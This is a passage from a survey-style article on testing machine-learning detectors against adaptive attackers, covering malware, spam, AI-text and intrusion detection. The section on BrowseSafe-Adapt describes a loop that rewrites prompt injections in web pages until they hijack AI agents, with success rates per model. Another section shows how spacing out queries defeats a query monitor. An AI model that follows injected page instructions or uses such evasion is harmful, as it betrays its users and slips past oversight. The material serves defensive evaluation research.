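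| Rank | 70.7% | 0.1% | 21.5% |
| Entropy | 23.4% | 21.3% | 22.7% |

LRR and Rank perform almost equally on unedited text, just as the spam filters did on unaltered mail. But with a fifth of the text replaced, LRR still detects 22%, while Rank detects almost nothing. Entropy is by far the worst detector on unedited text, but it beats Rank on edited text.

Rank collapses because a few unlikely words can outweigh everything else in its score, which is the average place of the text's tokens in the language model's list of guesses for each position. Machine text mostly uses the top guesses, but a human writer occasionally picks a word thousands of places down the list. Clipping limits how far any single token can move the score. It raised the average detection rate of all seven detectors at 20% replacement, but lowered it on unedited text for five of them, by 2.9 to 5.3 points.

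Li and colleagues also summarise each curve by its average height between 0% and 50% replacement. This is convenient for ranking detectors, but as with the AUC, a detector can score well because of its performance in conditions that a particular user will never meet.

The replacements in this experiment were passages of human text, not edits designed to evade the detectors. One variant put the replacements at the end of the text and used the human passages with the lowest probability under the language model. Binoculars still scored 65.3% on this variant, slightly better than with random replacement. A real attacker would look for the edits that weaken detection most, so these curves are upper bounds on robustness.

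Li and colleagues tested the detector Binoculars on RAID, a public benchmark of AI-written texts with eleven kinds of alteration. They measured each alteration by its edit rate, which is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns the original into the altered text, divided by the length of the longer text. Binoculars caught 80.0% of unedited texts, 74.3% of those with an edit rate up to 5%, 82.8% between 5% and 10%, 60.9% between 10% and 20%, and 57.9% between 20% and 50%. A true robustness curve cannot rise as the edit rate increases. This one rises between the 5% and 10% edit rates because each band contains a different mixture of alterations, and the kind of alteration matters as much as the amount. Binoculars caught 99.1% of texts with invisible spaces between the letters but only 43.6% of texts with synonyms swapped in, so an attacker who could choose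 between the two would use synonyms.

Li and colleagues also prove that once an attacker can edit enough of the text, no detector can guarantee a detection rate above its own worst false positive rate. Their proof uses a simplified model of language in which each token depends only on a fixed number of earlier ones. Suppose the AI is never more than r times as likely as some human writer to produce a given token next. An editor can then make the text statistically identical to that person's writing by replacing a share 1 − 1/r of the tokens in the right way, or half of them if r is 2. A real editor would not know the probabilities needed to do this, so the result limits what detectors can guarantee but does not predict what students or spammers will achieve.

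### How much the attacker should know

The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter, and researchers disagree about whether such an attacker is worth testing against.

The case for full knowledge comes from Kerckhoffs' principle, an 1883 rule in cryptography that a system should remain secure even if the enemy knows how it works. In encryption, the only secret is a key, which users can replace if it leaks. Carlini and colleagues apply the principle to machine learning, but allow a defender to keep limited information secret if an attacker cannot extract it by querying the system. They also note that robustness to an attacker with full knowledge implies robustness to one with less, but not the reverse. *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) describes the assumption of full knowledge as possibly unrepresentative, but useful because it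 gives an upper bound on the damage an attacker can do.

An attacker who does not know a detector's parameters can still collect its verdicts on test inputs, train a substitute on them, and use the substitute to plan the attack, as *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* (2014) points out. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) describes how security researchers did this to the email security company Proofpoint, whose product wrote its model's outputs into the headers of the emails it scanned. The researchers sent a large number of emails, trained a copy of the model on the results, and used the copy to design messages that got past the real filter.

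On the other side, Raff, who works at the security company CrowdStrike, and colleagues judge full-knowledge evasion impractical in most settings. They argue that someone able to steal a company's model and training data can usually reach their goal more easily another way, and that a malware author can evade antivirus products with off-the-shelf packing tools, without any machine learning. They also cite a study of image classifiers in which attacks with imperfect knowledge succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for attacks with full knowledge.

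The limited evidence about real attackers points the same way. *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023) reports that Apruzzese and colleagues, who worked with industry on the question, could not identify any attacker who computes gradients. A gradient shows which small changes to an input move the score fastest, and calculating it normally requires the model's parameters. Eykholt and colleagues recount that Apruzzese's group also examined a phishing detector in use and found only a few evasive pages, which relied on blurring, cropping and misspelling. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) adds that outsiders normally cannot query a network intrusion detector.

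This evidence concerns gradients more than evasion. Misspelling is also evasion, and it worked well enough for people to use it. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) notes that an attacker without gradients could try random changes and keep the best. Raff and colleagues themselves class evasion with partial or minimal knowledge as realistic. They also make an exception for antivirus software, because anyone can buy a copy and take it apart, as researchers did with Cylance. The researchers found the list that Cylance used to avoid false positives and added strings from it to malware, which Cylance then passed as benign.

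Raff and colleagues' second argument is about cost. Robust models tend to be less accurate on ordinary inputs. Suppose that an ordinary detector is right 95% of the time, that 1% of all inputs are attacks designed to fool it, and that all of these succeed. If every error costs the same, a robust detector needs at least 94.05% accuracy to be worth having, so it can give up less than one percentage point. This conclusion depends heavily on equal costs, though, and they note that a successful attack may cost orders of magnitude more than an ordinary mistake. If it costs 100 times as much, then by the same equation the robust detector can give up about 48 points, before counting the expense of training it.

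An attacker's capability also depends on the system around the model. Eykholt and colleagues argue that researchers give attackers unrestricted access to a model and assume the defender cannot notice. In one published attack on a hospital's detector of improper access to patient records, the attacker is a doctor or nurse with full knowledge of the model and partial knowledge of the access log. Eykholt and colleagues estimate that this partial knowledge amounts to nearly 25,000 log entries a week, whereas a doctor who sees 20 patients a day would observe about 140.

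They also tested simple monitoring on an image classifier trained to resist attacks. Without monitoring, an attack with full knowledge and one that relied only on queries each succeeded in all 100 trials. They then added a monitor that compares each query with the previous 50 and raises an alarm if two are nearly the same, since attackers tend to try many small variations on one input. Successes fell to 7 and 13, respectively. When the attackers put 35 rounds of harmless queries between their attempts, successes rose to 25 and 23, and with longer gaps the attacks almost always succeeded. The monitor therefore makes attacks slower and require more queries, but its protection depends on the attacker not knowing how many past queries it checks. It also offers no protection against an attacker who experiments on a private copy of the classifier.

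Full knowledge is therefore a reasonable main assumption for a detector that attackers can buy, copy or query freely. For an internal detector that gives outsiders no feedback, it works better as a worst-case bound, reported alongside results for a more plausible attacker.

A tester can report results for attackers who know different amounts about the detector. *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) does this with four attackers, against a detector whose components include signatures (patterns from known malware) and a static model. One attacker knows nothing about the components, another knows the signatures, another knows the model, and the last knows both. All four have the same goal and can make the same changes to a file, so any difference in the results comes from what they know. If a detector caught 90% of the first attacker's files and 5% of the last one's, a buyer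 would know that its protection depends almost entirely on keeping the signatures and model secret.

The comparison works only if the attackers have the same capabilities. In *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, the attacker with full knowledge changes the numbers the detector takes as input, while the black-box attacker edits real Windows programs, which must still run. These attackers differ in capability as well as knowledge, so a detector that withstands the full-knowledge attacker could still fail against the black-box one.

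A buyer with several threat models still does not know how likely each attacker is, or whether a monitor would catch them in time. Finding out requires testing the whole system. Cárdenas and Baras made the same point in 2006, describing the classifier as just one component of a larger system that needs to be evaluated as a whole.

### A threat model written out

Suppose an email provider scans attached Windows programs with a static detector. The provider has set the threshold so that the false positive rate is 0.1% per file. A complete threat model for a test of this detector might look like this, with one attacker who has only an ordinary account and another who has obtained a copy of the detector:

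| Item | Account holder | Attacker with a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Deliver as many malicious programs as possible, to any recipient | Same |
| Training data | Unknown, but can collect similar files from public sources | Known |
| Features | Knows only that the detector does not run the file | Known |
| Learning algorithm | Unknown | Known |
| Parameters | Unknown | Known, including the threshold |
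| Feedback | Delivered or blocked, for up to 100 test emails per program | Exact scores, without limit |
| Influence on training | None | None |
| Effect on the base rate | None | None |
| Inputs under control | Every malicious file, no benign file | Same |
| Permitted changes | Add data or code; the program must still run and do the same harm | Same |
| Budget | Additions of 0%, 1%, 5% and 10% of the file's original size | Same |

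The numbers are illustrative, but each one affects the result. An account holder with 1,000 test emails instead of 100 would be a stronger attacker and would need a separate curve. The provider might also block an account that sends 100 suspicious attachments, in which case testing the detector alone overstates what this attacker can do.

The test would produce two robustness curves, each with four points at a false positive rate of 0.1%. Neither curve would cover packing, which rewrites nearly all of a program, because the table allows only additions. Real attackers can pack their files, so the provider would have to test packing separately or state next to the result that it had not.

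## Producing the attack samples and searching hard enough

To turn a threat model like the email provider's into test data, a tester writes a program that simulates the attacker. The program can make only the changes the threat model permits, and it chooses them using only the knowledge and feedback the attacker would have. For each malicious file, it tries altered versions until one scores below the detector's threshold or the attacker's budget runs out. Robustness is the share of malicious files for which the program finds no version that gets through.

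Many researchers attack only the files that the detector caught to begin with, and report the attack success rate, which is the share of those files that they got past it. The two measures are related:

robustness = detection rate × (1 − attack success rate)

If a detector catches 80% of unaltered malware and the attack succeeds on half of the samples it catches, robustness is 40%, so a buyer can learn little from an attack success rate without the detection rate.

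### Altering the numbers or altering the file

A malware detector usually works on a list of numbers that another program extracts from the file. DREBIN, for instance, represents an Android app as a list of zeros and ones, each recording whether the app contains a particular permission, web address or other item. A feature-space attack changes this list, while a problem-space attack changes the app itself, which must still work after the change.

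*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) defines both kinds formally. Let z be a file and φ(z) the features the detector extracts from it. In feature space, the attacker looks for a change δ such that the detector classifies φ(z) + δ as benign, subject to simple rules such as "this feature can be added but not removed". In problem space, the attacker looks for a sequence of edits T such that the detector classifies φ(T(z)) as benign and T(z) is a realistic, working file.

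Feature-space attacks are popular because they are fast. *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training on Malware Classifiers* (Bostani, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2024) reports that two common ones take at most 0.09 seconds per sample, while attacks that edit real Android apps take more than 200 seconds.

The difficulty is turning the altered numbers back into a file. For most software, no procedure can turn a desired list of features into a program that has them. Some lists match no possible program. Others match one only approximately, because the code that adds a desired feature also adds features the attacker did not choose, which Pierazzi and colleagues call side-effect features.

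A feature-space test can therefore overstate the risk by giving the attacker combinations of features that no working program has, or understate it by limiting the attacker's changes too strictly. For example, a limit of 25 changed features would not restrict a real attacker who can add a block of code that changes 100 features at once without breaking the malware.

Pierazzi and colleagues ask anyone who designs a problem-space attack to state four constraints:

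- **Available transformations.** The tester lists the edits that the attacker can make, for example adding code but not removing it.
- **Preserved semantics.** The altered file must still do what the attacker needs. No general procedure can decide whether two programs behave identically, so the tester specifies a set of automated tests that both versions must pass.
- **Plausibility.** The altered file must look genuine to a person who inspects it. This is hard to automate and often requires human judges.
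- **Robustness to preprocessing.** The attack must survive any cleaning that the defender does before the detector reads the file, such as deleting code that never runs.

They found that earlier attacks on malware detectors often failed one of these. One attack added entries such as permissions to the manifest, the file in which an Android app declares what it needs. The malware still worked, but a defender could undo the attack by removing permissions that the code never used. Another attack may have changed what the apps did, which could explain why many of the altered apps failed. Pierazzi and colleagues then designed an attack to avoid these faults. It took a few minutes on average to produce an evasive version of a real app, both against DREBIN and against its hardened version with more even weights.

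The same constraints apply to other detectors. An altered spam message must still be readable, and a reworded prompt injection must still hijack the AI system that reads it. A test that doesn't check for this will count harmless text as successful attacks.

### A competition with both kinds of attack

The European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, a research network, organised a competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning. It tested the same Android detectors in both feature space and problem space. *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025) describes the rules and results. The paper's own detector, also called DeepTrust, was one of the entries.

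Entrants trained their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine benign apps for each malicious one. The attack tracks used 5,000 benign and 1,250 malicious apps from 2020 to 2022. To qualify for these tracks, a detector had to flag no more than 50 (1%) of the benign apps.

Track 1 was a feature-space attack. The simulated attacker knew which features the detector used, and could query it without limit and see its scores. The attacker could change up to 25, 50 or 100 features, some of which could only be added. The winner was the detector with the highest detection rate at 100 changes. Ties were broken by the detection rate at 50 changes, then at 25, then on unaltered malware, and finally by the lower false positive rate.

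Track 2 was a problem-space attack, in which the attacker edited real apps and could change at most 100 features. The attacker saw the scores but did not know the features. The program first tried each possible edit on a copy of the app and discarded any that corrupted the app or stopped it from building. The ranking used the detection rate under attack, with ties broken by the detection rate on unaltered malware and then by the false positive rate.

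Both attacks used a genetic algorithm. It keeps a pool of possible sets of edits, favours those that give the lowest scores, and recombines and randomly alters them to make the next pool.

Track 3 had no attacker and measured how well detectors performed on newer apps. It had four rounds of 25,000 apps each from 2020 to 2022, and detectors were ranked by a summary of their F1 scores across the rounds. There was no limit on false positives.

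The table shows five of the detectors. SecSVM is the version of DREBIN with more even weights. SVM-CB limits the weights of features that are unstable over time. C-PCT is a neural network that learns from data in chronological batches, and DeepTrust passes each app through a sequence of neural networks.

| Detector | False positive rate | Detection, unaltered | 25 changes, feature space | 100 changes, feature space | 100 changes, problem space | F1 over time |
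|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98% | 78.3% | 43.3% | 19.9% | 77.7% | 0.78 |
| SecSVM | 0.44% | 75.4% | 15.0% | 5.4% | 11.7% | 0.77 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82% | 75.4% | 4.2% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 0.76 |
| C-PCT | 0.40% | 59.6% | 4.6% | 0.2% | 35.8% | 0.62 |
| DREBIN | 0.36% | 77.3% | 0.5% | 0.0% | 3.8% | 0.79 |

DeepTrust won Track 1. C-PCT had the best result of the official entries in Track 2, where DeepTrust's developers ran their detector outside the competition. DREBIN won Track 3, which tested detectors over time, but performed worst under the attacks in the other two tracks.

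C-PCT shows how a feature-space result can mislead. With 100 changes in feature space (Track 1), it caught 0.2% of the malware, while SecSVM caught 5.4%. When the attacker had to edit real apps (Track 2), C-PCT caught 35.8%, three times as much as SecSVM. Someone who expected attacks on real apps and had only the Track 1 results would have chosen the wrong detector. However, the attacker in Track 2 also knew less, which accounts for some of the difference between the tracks.

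The results are limited because the 1% rule only caps the false positive rate, and the detectors' actual rates differed. DeepTrust flagged 49 benign apps, one below the limit, while SecSVM flagged 22 and DREBIN 18. With a looser threshold, the other detectors would have caught somewhat more malware.

The check on edited apps was also weak, because an app can build without errors and still crash or no longer do any harm. Pierazzi and colleagues' second constraint would require testing what the app does when it runs. If some of the evasive apps in Track 2 no longer worked, the detectors are more robust than the table suggests.

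### Why a measured figure is an upper limit

DeepTrust's detection rate fell from 78.3% to 77.7% in the problem-space test, which means it detected eight fewer of the 1,250 apps. Either the other apps have almost no evasive versions within the budget, or the genetic algorithm failed to find them.

The search may have missed evasive versions of the apps. DeepTrust is designed so that different networks can produce the score for different versions of an app, which makes the score a poor guide for an attacker who improves an app step by step. This would hamper a genetic algorithm that relies on the score, but evasive versions could still exist. A search designed around DeepTrust's internal stages would be a better test.

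No search can settle the matter by failing. Robustness R requires the detector to catch every version of a malicious input x in A(x), the set that the budget allows. A test tries only some of them, B(x), and so measures a different figure:

M = Pr[s(x′) > t for every x′ in B(x)]

If the detector catches every version in A(x), it also catches every version in the smaller set B(x), so M is at least as high as R. Trying more versions can lower M but never raise it. A tester who runs several attacks should therefore count a file as evasive if any of them succeeded on it, instead of averaging their success rates.

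This holds only if the threat model allows every version tried. If a feature-space attack uses impossible combinations of features, M can fall below R. The figure also has sampling error because the test uses a limited number of files.

### Checking the search

The simplest check is to give the attack more steps or more queries and see whether the figure falls. Yocam, Vaidyan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Literacy*, a paper on teaching AI security in schools, did this with small image classifiers that were right 79.3% of the time on unaltered images. They compared an attack that takes one step along the gradient with an attack that takes ten. The budget is the largest permitted change to any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 255:

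| Budget | Accuracy, one step | Accuracy, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.1% | 34.9% |
| 2 | 19.7% | 8.1% |
| 4 | 5.8% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 2.3% | 0.0% |

At a budget of 2, the weaker attack makes the classifiers look more than twice as robust as the stronger one does. The tester should keep adding steps until the robustness figure stops falling.

If adding steps makes an attack weaker, something is wrong with its settings. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) attacked a neural network that detects phishing web addresses and averaged its accuracy over budgets from 0 to 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The average was 0.610 under a one-step attack and 0.725 under a ten-step attack. They traced this to the step size. Ten steps of 0.01 can move a feature by at most 0.1, so the ten-step attack could not use the full budget once it exceeded 0.1.

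Even if the figure has stopped falling, the attack may be wrong for the type of model. Rajhans and Khawarev also attacked XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up the outputs of many decision trees. Each tree applies a series of tests, such as whether a feature is above 0.5, so a tiny change to an input usually leaves every test result, and therefore the score, unchanged. An attack that estimates gradients by making tiny changes to each feature gets no useful information when the score stays the same.

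Under a gradient attack, XGBoost's average accuracy was 0.980, compared with 0.981 on unaltered inputs. When Rajhans and Khawarev instead used an attack that tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, average accuracy was 0.362. The random attack needed only 150 queries per input, while the gradient attack used 980 at each budget. In a separate test, raising the gradient attack from 20 steps to 200 did not change the result, so a tester who had only checked for a plateau would have reported that the detector was almost immune.

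Both attacks could change features by fractions of a standard deviation. Such changes are impossible in a real web address, because the features take only two or three values, so neither figure estimates the real risk from phishing. The comparison between the attacks is still informative because both could make them.

A random-change control can show that a search is worse than no search. Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro (2026), in *More Is Never Less*, simulated attackers who add up to 100 fragments of code from benign Android apps to malware. Against DeepDrebin, the neural network that reads DREBIN's features, they had the following success rates on malware that the detector originally caught:

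| How the attacker chooses fragments | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| At random from all fragments | 49.5% |
| At random from fragments that change the detector's features | 76.8% |
| AdvDroidZero, a search guided by queries | 30.2% |
| EvadeDroid, which keeps a random fragment only if the score falls | 99.4% |
| With full knowledge of the detector | 100.0% |

The version of AdvDroidZero adapted for this test did worse than random choice. A tester who used only that attack would have concluded that DeepDrebin still catches about 70% of the malware it originally caught, when the right answer was none. The random control is easy to program and would have exposed the problem immediately.

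An attack with full knowledge of the detector is not always the strongest. Bostani and colleagues found that EvadeDroid, which uses no information about the detector's internals, often outperformed a full-knowledge attack against neural networks that they had trained to resist attacks. The two attacks changed apps in different ways, and full knowledge of the detector could not make up for a less useful set of changes. Testers should therefore run both kinds of attack.

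Sometimes the tester can try every allowed attack. If the attacker may use at most two edits from a list of 20, each file has only 211 versions, including the original, and a program can test them all. When a spam filter adds up weighted features, the attack by Biggio and colleagues finds the best set of word changes just by sorting the weights. Exact searches are also possible for some intrusion detectors. In these cases M equals R for the files tested, so no better search can lower the figure.

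### Attacks that revise failed attempts

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs or adjusts for a particular detector. Athalye et al. (2018) and Tramèr et al. (2020) argued that apparent robustness collapses under such attacks, as Yocam et al. recount. Anyone proposing a new defence therefore has to ask how an attacker who had read the proposal would respond, and test that attack too.

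BrowseSafe-Adapt, a recent system, automates part of this for prompt injection. In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 38,675 web pages with prompt injections, most of which came from real websites. BrowseSafe-Adapt takes one of these pages, inserts the original injection, and has an AI agent attempt an ordinary task on the page in a sandbox, where it can do no damage.

Before the run, the researchers define what counts as success for the attacker, such as a false statement in the agent's answer or a change to a stored file. If the attack fails, a program identifies the unmet parts of the goal. A language model then reviews what the agent did, and a second model rewrites the injection. The second model can change the injection's wording, formatting and position, but not the user's task or the rest of the page. The sandbox returns to its starting state before each new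 attempt.

BrowseSafe-Adapt keeps an archive of earlier attempts, because repeatedly revising the latest one would produce many similar attacks. It groups the attempts by strategy and by the part of the goal they failed to achieve. It favours groups that came closest to success, gives a bonus to groups it has tried less often, and sometimes starts again from the original injection and the best attempts so far.

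Chen and colleagues tested seven agents on 1,024 tasks each, with up to 64 attempts per task. The original injections succeeded on 0.5% to 4.0% of tasks, depending on the agent. Revised injections succeeded on 30.7% of tasks against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.2% against GPT-5.5, and between 78.8% and 95.4% against the other five. A test that only replayed known injections would have made all seven agents look almost equally safe.

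A control that repeated the unrevised injection would help interpret these figures, because agents do not always respond to the same page in the same way. If an unrevised injection had an independent 4% chance of success on every attempt, it would succeed at least once in 64 attempts about 93% of the time. Repetition could therefore explain most of the increase for the agent that rose from 4.0% to 93.6%. It is a much less likely explanation for Kimi K2's rise from 0.6% to 95.4%, since 64 attempts at 0.6% would produce at least one success only about a third of the time.

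The figures are for agents, not detectors, so they have no false positive rate. A tester could use the same loop on a detector by keeping its threshold fixed and counting an attempt as successful only if the injection gets past the detector and still hijacks the agent.

### Guarantees against added content

For some detectors and some attacks, a proof can replace the search. Suppose the detector reads a set S of features, and its score f never falls when the set grows. Such a detector is called monotone. Suppose it flags a malicious file, so that f(S) > t, and the attacker then adds any set of features A:

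f(S ∪ A) ≥ f(S), because the score never falls when the set grows.

f(S) > t, so f(S ∪ A) > t, and the detector still flags the file.

The proof holds regardless of what the attacker knows, how many queries they make or how much they add. So if the threat model allows only additions, a monotone detector's robustness equals its ordinary detection rate at every budget.

In most detectors, adding features to a file can lower its score, because benign features count as evidence that the file is harmless. Suppose a malicious feature adds 3 to the score, each benign feature subtracts 1, and the threshold is 0. An attacker who adds four benign features lowers the score to −1 without removing anything. The developer can prevent this by banning negative weights, which makes the detector monotone (adding features never lowers the score), but the detector then loses useful evidence. If a benign app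 contains every feature of some malicious app, a monotone detector must give the benign app at least as high a score.

This loss can be severe. When Herzog and colleagues banned negative weights throughout DeepDrebin, its F1 fell from 37.5 to 13.1 on a scale of 100. Banning them only in the last layer still lowered F1 by 20 points, and the full-knowledge attack still succeeded every time because the earlier layers let benign features cancel malicious ones.

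Their own detector, MalSets, restricts the model less. A neural network whose weights can have any sign turns each feature of the app, such as the name of a permission, into a list of 200 numbers. For each position in the list, MalSets takes the highest value among all the app's features. Adding a feature can raise these maximums but cannot lower them. The final score is a weighted sum of the maximums with no negative weights, so adding a feature cannot lower the score either.

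MalSets also processes every feature as text, including feature names that did not exist when it was trained. The other detectors in the comparison used a fixed list of 10,000 features. With that list, 32% of malicious apps had no feature that would let a monotone detector separate them from some benign app, compared with 3% when all features were included.

Herzog and colleagues used 224,965 apps from Google Play. They trained each detector on apps from 2021, updated it every month with labels for 400 apps, and tested it from July 2022 to December 2024. The table gives F1 without an attack and the success rate of the full-knowledge attack on detected malware. The last column gives F1 when the attacker altered all malware and the monthly updates included altered apps. A range in that column means that two versions of the attack gave different results. The attacker stopped as soon as the detector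 classified the app as benign in one version, and continued until the detector was also unlikely to select the app for labelling in the other.

| Detector | F1, no attack | Attack success rate | F1, all malware altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalSets without the monotone score | 48.1 | 96.5% | 30.3–36.7 |
| DRMD (neural network) | 43.6 | 100% | 32.3–34.1 |
| MalSets | 38.4 | 0% | 38.4 |
| DeepDrebin | 37.5 | 100% | 17.4–17.7 |
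| MonoGBT (monotone decision trees) | 23.9 | 0% | 23.9 |

The 0% for MalSets follows from the proof, so that result only confirms that the program works as designed. The experiment also shows that MalSets scores almost 10 points lower on F1 than the same design without the monotone score. However, MalSets is 1.7 to 8.1 points better when the attacker alters all malware and analysts keep labelling new samples. If attackers alter only some of the malware, the version without the guarantee may well do better overall. F1 combines detection and false alarms, so these figures do not give a detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

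The guarantee does not cover attacks that remove or disguise features. Renaming an app component, for instance, deletes the old name from the feature set as well as adding a new one. The attacker in Track 2 of the SaTML competition could do this, so the guarantee would not have applied there. The guarantee also fails if the added content causes the feature extractor to miss some of the original features. It does not cover poisoning either, since an attacker could influence the monthly updates by adding malicious features to benign apps.

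Herzog and colleagues write that MalSets also withstands the removal of benign features because it is monotone, but monotonicity does not imply this. Removing a feature can never raise a monotone score and may lower it, so the claim would need separate evidence that benign features contribute nothing to the score.

Other guarantees cover different changes, and each holds only for the changes covered by its proof. Herzog and colleagues describe smoothing methods, which can guarantee that a detector's verdict survives edits of limited size to a file's raw bytes. They also cite PDF detectors that researchers formally verified for specific properties, such as resistance to the insertion of pages from benign documents.

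### What adversarial training gains and costs

A more common defence is adversarial training, in which the developer attacks the model while training it and teaches it to classify the altered samples correctly. In symbols, the developer chooses the model's parameters θ to solve:

minimise over θ the average of max loss(θ, x′), where x′ ranges over A(x)

The loss measures how wrong the model is. Finding the maximum loss is the same search problem the attacker faces, and the developer has to solve it approximately for many samples at every stage of training. If the search misses some kind of evasive sample, the model does not learn to catch it.

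Adversarial training can substantially improve detection of altered malware. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues compared an ordinary neural network with an adversarially trained version on the data from Track 1. The detection rate rose from 15.3% to 37.7% with 25 changed features, and from 5.2% to 9.6% with 100. But the false positive rate also rose, from 0.38% (19 benign apps) to 1.56% (78). The trained version caught more unaltered malware as well, 84.2% instead of 75.4%. Some of the apparent gain in robustness may therefore come from flagging more apps.

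Another result from the same paper allows a fairer comparison, because a more weakly trained network had the same false positive rate as SecSVM, 0.44%. The network caught 17.0% of malware with 25 changes and 4.3% with 100 changes, while SecSVM caught 15.0% and 5.4%. The network therefore had no clear advantage over SecSVM, a much simpler detector with evenly spread weights.

How much adversarial training lowers ordinary performance depends heavily on the model. Bostani and colleagues trained more than 1,000 Android malware detectors. On DREBIN's features, adversarial training with up to 100 changes lowered the F1 of a linear detector from 86.1 to 72.6. The F1 of a neural network trained with up to 50 changes rose from 88.9 to 89.7. Linear detectors have one weight per feature and cannot adapt to the altered samples without misclassifying more ordinary ones. In Rajhans and Khawarev's tests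 on phishing and network intrusions, adversarial training raised a neural network's average accuracy under attack by 0.08 to 0.12 and lowered its accuracy on unaltered inputs by 2% to 4%.

Training on realistic attack samples reduced the damage to linear detectors. With a problem-space attack instead of a feature-space one, the linear detector's F1 fell only to 85.1. Bostani and colleagues suggest that impossible samples make the model robust in regions where no real app could be, while worsening its performance in the regions where real apps are.

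Realistic samples take a long time to produce, however. Bostani and colleagues cut the time per sample from over 200 seconds to about one by calculating in advance how each edit changes the features. Even so, one pass through the training data could take around 15 hours for a neural network.

Training a detector against one attack can leave it weak against another. A neural network trained against a realistic full-knowledge attack gained 63.6% in robust accuracy (the share of altered malware it still caught) against that attack, but only 0.3% against EvadeDroid. Training the same kind of network with a less realistic feature-space attack raised robust accuracy by 59.3% against the full-knowledge attack and 48.4% against EvadeDroid.

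## Why robustness to one attack class does not carry over to another

Training a detector against one attack may do nothing to stop another, even if both attackers want the same thing. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* gives an example using AdvDA, a detector that converts each Windows program into an image, scores the image with a neural network, and retrains every month. The PGD attack uses the network's gradients to change every pixel slightly, while the MalGuise attack edits the program itself by rerouting some of its function calls through added code. The researchers trained separate versions of AdvDA against each attack and then ran both attacks on every version.

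| Trained against | PGD success rate | MalGuise success rate | Detection rate, unaltered malware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| PGD | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| MalGuise | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |

These are averages over five months and over false positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%. Training against MalGuise gave no protection from PGD. Training against PGD seems to help a little against MalGuise, but the improvement is much smaller than the month-to-month variation, and some other versions trained against PGD did worse than the original detector.

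The protection did not extend even to larger pixel changes made by the same attack. When the researchers trained a version against changes of up to 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, PGD succeeded 3.2% of the time with changes of up to 2 and 75.9% of the time with changes of up to 8.

One suggested defense is to run a separate detector for each of two attacks and raise an alarm if either flags the file. An attacker would then have to evade both. But two detectors that each flag 1% of benign files could together flag up to 2%, and a third kind of attack might still evade both. *Phantomware* (2026) likewise concludes that training on more kinds of attack does not by itself make a malware detector robust to a broader range of future malware.

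### Altered attacks and new attacks

Attackers can also use kinds of attack the developer has never seen, often called zero-day attacks. Testers have few samples of these, so some researchers use altered versions of known attacks as substitutes. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, Abdulhamid Zaro tested network intrusion detectors on both altered and unfamiliar attacks. The detectors caught nearly all the altered attacks but missed most of the unfamiliar ones.

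The data came from CIC-IDS2017, a public collection of network traffic from five days of recording. Each example is a flow, which is a set of statistics about one exchange between machines. Zaro used a release in which other researchers had corrected errors in the flows and labels, and then removed duplicates, leaving 1.7 million flows with 82 features each. The attacks belong to six families:

- denial of service (DoS), which overloads a server
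- distributed denial of service (DDoS), which does this from many machines at once
- port scanning, which looks for services to attack
- password guessing
- botnet traffic, from machines under an attacker's remote control
- attacks on websites

Zaro tested two detectors that use decision trees, random forest and XGBoost, and two neural networks, a 1D-CNN and an FT-Transformer. Zaro set the thresholds to target a 1% false positive rate on separate benign flows, and ran everything with five random seeds, which changed the training and test flows and the models' starting state.

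In the test with altered attacks, the simulated attacker could change 42 features that depend on what the attacker's own machine sends and when, such as packet sizes and the time between packets. The victim's replies stayed the same. A budget limited how much each feature could change, measured on a standardised logarithmic scale. In ordinary units, a budget of 0.05 lets the attacker change a typical feature by a factor of about 1.18, and a budget of 0.2 by a factor of about 1.9, which roughly doubles or halves it. Zaro tried several attack methods and reported the lowest detection rate any of them produced with a budget of at most 0.2.

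The test with new attacks is called leave-one-attack-family-out testing. Zaro trained each detector on benign traffic and five of the six attack families, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this for every family. Fomin's test on prompt injection similarly left out whole datasets, but in Zaro's test the network and recording method stayed the same and only the kind of attack was new.

| Detection rate at 1% FPR | Random forest | XGBoost | 1D-CNN | FT-Transformer |
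|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known attacks, unaltered | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| Known attacks, altered | 99.7% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 94.6% |
| **New family, average of six** | **76.2%** | **40.2%** | **25.8%** | **22.8%** |
| New: DoS | 98.8% | 97.9% | 4.3% | 3.8% |
| New: DDoS | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| New: port scanning | 48.1% | 9.7% | 5.8% | 6.9% |
| New: password guessing | 57.3% | 4.2% | 0.0% | 2.3% |
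| New: botnet | 94.0% | 20.6% | 28.5% | 17.6% |
| New: website attacks | 58.8% | 8.7% | 16.3% | 6.2% |

Using the robustness figure to predict performance on new attacks would give errors of 24 to 72 percentage points. The figure would also be a poor guide to which detector to buy. Random forest and XGBoost tie on altered attacks, but random forest catches almost twice as many new ones. The FT-Transformer beats the 1D-CNN on altered attacks but does slightly worse on new ones.

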